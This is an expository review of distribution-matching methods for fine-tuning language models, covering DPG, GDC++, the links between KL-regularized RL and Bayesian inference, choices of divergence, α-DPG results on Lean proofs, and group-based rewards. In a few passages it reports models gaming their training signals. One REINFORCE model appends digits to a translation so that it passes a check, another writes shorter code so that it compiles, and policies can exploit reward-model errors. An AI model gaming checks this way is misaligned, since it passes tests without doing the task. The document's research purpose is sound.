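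### A baseline to reduce noise

DPG estimates its updates from random samples, and the estimates are noisy. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, borrowed a remedy from reinforcement learning, where it is common to subtract the average reward from each reward. In DPG the weight P(x)/π(x) plays the part of the reward, and its average under the policy is

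Σₓ π(x) · P(x)/π(x) = Σₓ P(x) = Z

This average, called the baseline, stays the same throughout training, so samples from every stage can help to estimate it. When the texts come from a proposal q, the new weight is

P(x)/q(x) − Z · π(x)/q(x)

The subtraction changes the noise in the updates but not their average. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so it cannot make all texts more probable at once, and the average of ∇ log π(x) under the policy is zero. If the policy already matched the target and served as its own proposal, every text would have the weight Z under the old rule, and each random batch would still change the policy. Under the new rule, every weight would be zero and the policy would not change.

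Korbak and colleagues called the improved method GDC++ and tried it on ten tasks similar to those in the 2021 paper. It came closer to the target than GDC and satisfied the constraints slightly better. The advantage was greatest with small batches. For "amazing", GDC++ reached a rate of 50% after 1 million samples with batches of 256 texts, but needed 4 million with batches of 2,048. GDC with batches of 256 never reached 50%. The baseline made training more efficient and steadier, but training for the rarest properties still starts with almost no useful samples.

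### Models that respond to a prompt

The 2021 method trains a model that writes from nothing, whereas most applications give the model an input, such as a sentence to translate. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended DPG to this case and presented the work at ICML 2022. Each prompt c has its own target,

p(x | c) = a(x | c) · b(x, c) / Z(c)

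and a single policy learns to be close to all of these targets on average.

The learning rate can no longer absorb the constant Z, because Z differs from prompt to prompt. If half of the base model's translations of one sentence pass the test, but only 1 in 200 of its translations of another do, leaving out Z(c) gives the first sentence 100 times as much influence on training. Conditional DPG therefore draws several outputs for each prompt, estimates Z(c) as the average of their weights, and divides by that estimate.

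Korbak and colleagues tested this on prompts that the models had not seen in training. In one task, T5-small, an early Google model, had to write number words as digits when translating from English into French, so that "two" became "2" and not "deux". The share of translations that used digits in this way rose from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality. With REINFORCE, the model learned to append all the digits to the end of the sentence, which passed the test but ruined the translation. Ziegler's method kept the model so close to the original that it hardly improved.

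In another task, GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, had to complete Python functions. The share of functions that compiled rose from about 40% to about 65%, while the functions kept their usual length and complexity. A model trained with REINFORCE wrote shorter functions, which have fewer places for mistakes. In a news summarization task, each summary had to name at least four people, places or other entities, all of which occur in the article. Training made the summaries more faithful to the articles and closer to summaries written by people, even though no human-written summaries were used in training.

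Treating Z as the same for every prompt made results much worse on summaries but only a little worse on code, where Z varied less between prompts. This supports the explanation of why the division matters.

All these constraints were pointwise. Korbak and colleagues left percentage constraints to future work. To use one, the user would first have to decide what the percentage refers to. For example, a requirement that half of all answers mention a woman could apply to each prompt separately, which would require a λ for every prompt, or only to the answers across all prompts.

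## Distribution matching compared with reward maximization

GDC starts from a stated target distribution, while KL-regularized RL starts from a reward and a penalty weight β. In the paper that introduced GDC++, Korbak and colleagues proved that KL-regularized RL has a target as well. Maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL, KL(π‖p), to

p(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

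where r(x) is the reward.

### The proof and what follows from it

Substituting the formula for p into the reverse KL gives

KL(π‖p) = average under π of [log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β + log Z]

= KL(π‖a) − (1/β) · average of r(x) + log Z

= log Z − (1/β) · [average of r(x) − β · KL(π‖a)]

The last bracket is the penalized objective. Neither Z nor β depends on the policy, so any change to the policy that raises the objective lowers the divergence in proportion. This holds for every policy, not only the best one, so both descriptions lead to the same training steps.

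With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the optimal policy's odds of passing are the base model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). If 1 in 1,000 of the base model's texts has the desired property, its odds are 1 to 999. A β of 0.2 multiplies these odds by 148, so the optimal policy passes about 13% of the time. A β of 0.1 multiplies them by 22,026, so the optimal policy passes 96% of the time.

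Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, solves this formula for the β that gives a desired pass rate. To reach 90%, β has to be 0.45 if half of the base model's outputs pass, 0.23 if a tenth do, and 0.11 if 1 in 1,000 do. The same β can therefore give different pass rates for different base models, and Dymetman considers the pass rate easier to interpret than β. As β approaches zero, the target approaches a(x)b(x)/Z, which is GDC's target for a pointwise constraint.

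The formula also covers constraints on percentages. If β is 1 and the reward is λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x), the target is a(x) · exp(Σλᵢφᵢ(x)) / Z, the same exponential form that GDC uses. In the biography example, if the reward is 2.53 for each biography of a woman and 0 for any other, 50% of biographies are about women at the optimum. Korbak and colleagues' claim that a reward calculated for a single text cannot define a distributional constraint therefore holds only without a KL penalty.

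GDC's contribution here is to derive the reward of 2.53 from the requested 50% of biographies about women and the base model's 7.4%. If the base model already wrote 18.58% of its biographies about women, the same reward would produce 74%. Korbak and colleagues make a weaker objection that the algebra doesn't refute. They object that in KL-regularized RL, the reward and a β "without a clear meaning" determine the target, and nobody chooses it explicitly.

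The equivalence holds in only one direction. DPG's weight P(x)/π(x) resembles a reward, but its average under the policy π is always Z, the normalizing constant of P, so changing the policy cannot increase it.

### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence from the reward. In the example above, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 22,026 gives posterior odds of about 22 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. Training a policy is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest member of a manageable family of distributions.

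The "evidence" here is an assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. The user sets its strength through β, which Bayes' rule does not determine, whereas in ordinary inference the observations determine how far to update.

The Bayesian reading separates the problem of defining the distribution the model should have from the problem of producing samples from it. A disappointing model may have the wrong target or approximate the right one poorly, and the remedies differ. The separation also allows training and filtering to be compared as two ways to sample from the same target. GDC keeps the two problems separate by fixing the λs before DPG begins.

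### The argument against the reinforcement learning framing

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go on to ask whether reinforcement learning is a suitable framework for tuning language models at all. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reward maximization without divergence minimization makes a language model degenerate.
2. Divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well, as GDC shows.
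3. Therefore the success of KL-regularized RL comes from minimizing a divergence and not from maximizing a reward.

They call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for showing that either of two functions can occur without the other. They add that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not make pure maximization adequate. They say a single best output is not enough even for translation or summarization, because a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is and the single most probable output is often poor.

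*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the claim about degeneration. It attributes mode collapse to the average-reward objective itself, and a KL penalty only counteracts that objective's effect without removing the cause. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. This ratio closely resembles DPG's weight P(x)/π(x).

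In practice, however, an explicit KL penalty often adds little over stopping training early, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues noted in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Some developers of later reasoning models drop the penalty altogether because, Dymetman reports, they find it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The resulting models solve more problems and do not produce gibberish, perhaps partly because a program that checks answers has fewer loopholes than a sentiment classifier. Early stopping also keeps a policy near the base model, so these cases are stronger evidence against needing an explicit penalty than against needing to stay close to the base model.

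*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes even unpenalized reinforcement learning as distribution matching. With a pass-or-fail reward, the target is the policy's own distribution restricted to correct answers, so the target changes whenever the policy does. An ideal update would preserve the relative probabilities of correct answers, but real updates use random samples, and under certain conditions the accumulated noise reduces variety on average, even if every output earns the same reward. This view explains how diversity can decline gradually, but it weakens the original argument, because if successful and degenerate training both count as divergence minimization, divergence minimization cannot explain the difference between them.

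The evidence from GDC was also limited in 2022, and came mostly from small models with simple constraints. It showed that divergence minimization could work without a conventional reward, but not that it could replace reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

Even if both premises hold, the reward still determines what the model learns, because without it the target would be the base model. The argument is only against reward maximization as an explanation of that learning. No experiment on KL-regularized RL alone could show whether maximization or distribution matching is the better explanation, since both describe the same objective. The distributional description is useful because it suggests changes to the target or the divergence that are hard to see when the objective is described as reward maximization.

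Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede several limits. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy can exploit its errors. In two projects they cite, human annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time, so it is unclear whose preferences the target should represent. Their account also does not explain why, in a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, average reward grew roughly with the square root of KL(π‖a) throughout training. Algebra explains the pattern for targets close to the base model, where the gain in average reward is about σ√(2 · KL(p‖a)) and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. It does not explain why the pattern continues further away.

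### Forward and reverse KL

If a policy could match the target exactly, every divergence would lead to the same result. Real policies can't, so the choice of divergence determines which errors they make. Forward KL is an average over the target's texts, so it heavily penalizes a policy for giving very low probability to texts that the target often produces. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's texts, so it heavily penalizes a policy for producing texts that the target rarely or never produces, but the policy can miss whole regions of the target with little penalty.

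Dymetman demonstrates both errors with three-token strings. Each token is 0, 1 or 2, and a string is correct if its last token equals its first. The policy conditions only on the preceding token, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. About 35% of the base model's strings are correct. The policy that minimizes forward KL to the filtered target still produces varied strings, but only 39% of them are correct. KL-regularized RL with β = 0.1 produces a policy that is almost always correct, but 97% of its strings are "000". The target assigns about half of its probability to strings whose tokens are not all the same, such as "010".

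A smaller β makes the ideal target more accurate but worsens collapse in a policy that cannot represent it exactly. Dymetman also saw collapse in a policy that could represent the target exactly, because early training quickly concentrated on a few correct strings. Starting from a policy trained with a larger β reduced the problem. These toy results show how collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in large models.

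*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended DPG to the family of f-divergences. Each divergence turns the ratio p(x)/π(x) into a different weight for the text x. The table shows these weights, with constants chosen so that a text gets zero weight when the policy gives it its target probability.

| Text's probability under the target | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
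|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times that under the policy | +999 | +6.9 | +6.2 |
| Same as under the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −1 | −∞ | −0.69 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions are from their average. Its weights don't explode for a rare text that the model neglects, as they do with forward KL, or become infinite for a text that the target forbids, as they do with reverse KL.

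Go and colleagues compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, including required words, gender and religious bias, factual summaries and code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task, but Jensen–Shannon often beat GDC's forward KL by a wide margin. The differences persisted in models from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Training with Jensen–Shannon sometimes even produced a lower forward KL than the original DPG, which is trained to minimize forward KL. On those tasks DPG must have failed to find the best policy available to it, so some of GDC's shortfall was a training problem.

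### A test on mathematical proofs

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) applied the pointwise target to the much harder task of writing proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A text passes the test if its proof is correct. Their base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. They trained it on about 10,000 problems, with four attempts per problem at each step, and tested it on 200 others.

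Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. They capped the weights at 10 because training is otherwise unstable when α is small. They compared the method mainly with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one success in 256 attempts.

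| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO trained to maximize pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty was much more reliable than the base model on a single attempt, but it solved 11 fewer problems when both had 256 attempts. On one problem, it wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. Low values of α avoided this loss, while values near 1 gave results like GRPO's. This is good evidence that minimizing a divergence without maximizing reward can work on a demanding task, and that the choice of divergence matters.

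The evidence that it can solve problems the base model can't is weaker. The best pass@256 score is only four problems higher than the base model's and two higher than that of GRPO trained for pass@k. The scores are also noisy. Pass@256 fell from 86.0% at α = 0.96 to 81.5% at 0.97, then rose to 83.5% at 0.98. GRPO with a strong penalty came close to forward KL on both measures. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one task and one base model.

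They conclude that the target is sound and that the divergence causes the loss of diversity. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also calls for alternatives to reverse KL in reasoning training. According to Dymetman, its forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon versions improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

### Whether the target itself has collapsed

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, accept the same equivalence but locate the problem in the target. Their analysis rests on the ratio between the target probabilities of two texts:

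p(x)/p(y) = [a(x)/a(y)] · exp([r(x) − r(y)]/β)

The probability of one text relative to another grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, scoring 0.01 higher multiplies a text's relative probability by about 22,000. A policy that matched this target perfectly would have almost no variety, whatever algorithm trained it. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

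When two texts have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the base model. Lowering β therefore does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. Reversing the penalty to KL(a‖π) does not necessarily help either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also changes the target, and that training does not follow the gradient of a forward KL. The usual intuition that forward KL covers everything therefore does not apply when it is used as a penalty.

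GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good outputs that the base model rarely produces. If one correct answer is 100 times as likely as another under the base model and β is 0.1, the rarer one needs an extra reward of 0.1 · ln 100 ≈ 0.46 to become equally likely in the target. They report more diversity without a loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

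The two diagnoses partly concern different goals. Kruszewski and colleagues want to preserve the base model's variety, including its preferences among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues want good answers to be equally likely, so they see those inherited preferences as a fault. The exponential effect matters most with graded rewards, such as scores from a reward model. It cannot explain why a model trained on pass-or-fail rewards solves fewer Lean problems than its base model. The filtered target makes every correct proof more likely, so the decline must come from the approximation or the training.

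### Rewards that depend on the group

GDC's clearest advantage over ordinary rewards remained its ability to control what percentage of outputs have a given property. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, obtained similar control by making each output's reward depend on the other outputs. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, sorts them into categories and compares each category's frequency with its target.

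Suppose the target is 20% for each of five languages, and a group of 16 answers contains eight in Spanish and one in Hindi. The simplest version of the reward is the target share minus the actual share, which is −0.30 for each Spanish answer and +0.14 for the Hindi one. Other divergences give other versions. With reverse KL, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the target share to the actual share, which is −0.92 for each Spanish answer and +1.16 for the Hindi one. In both versions, the penalty for Spanish shrinks as Spanish becomes less common and reaches zero when its share is 20%.

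This avoids the objection that no single text can meet or break a percentage, because the reward is no longer a fixed property of one text. It also offers an answer to a question conditional DPG left open, which is what a percentage should refer to when a model responds to prompts. Kulkarni and colleagues applied the percentage to each prompt separately, and they also give a version that pools the counts across prompts. The method doesn't require calculating λ, but its target covers only the categories, so preserving the rest of the base model's distribution depends on a separate KL penalty.

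They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems in five natural languages and programming problems in five programming languages. The base model answered almost entirely in English and Python, so they first used supervised training to make it capable of answering in every language. Training only for correctness then shifted its answers towards Chinese on one mathematics benchmark, Spanish on the other and Python on the programming tasks. With the group reward, its answers stayed close to evenly split among the five languages on both mathematics benchmarks.

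A harder target excluded two languages and split the answers equally among the other three. Reverse KL fitted this target best on all three benchmarks, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.006 nats on each, compared with 0.022 to 0.095 for the simplest reward. In a separate exercise where every listed answer was correct, forward KL fitted best, so this study also found no method that was best in every case.

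This control lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training for correctness alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 80.2% to 84.0%, compared with 86.7%. Part of the loss may come from making the model answer in languages it handles less well, but the experiments do not separate this from other causes.

Rare categories are a problem here, as they are in GDC. A category with a 1% share is missing from about 85% of groups of 16 answers, and GRPO cannot reward answers that were not sampled. If all 16 answers fall into one category, they receive the same frequency reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In some runs, a category included in the target fell below 2% of the outputs.
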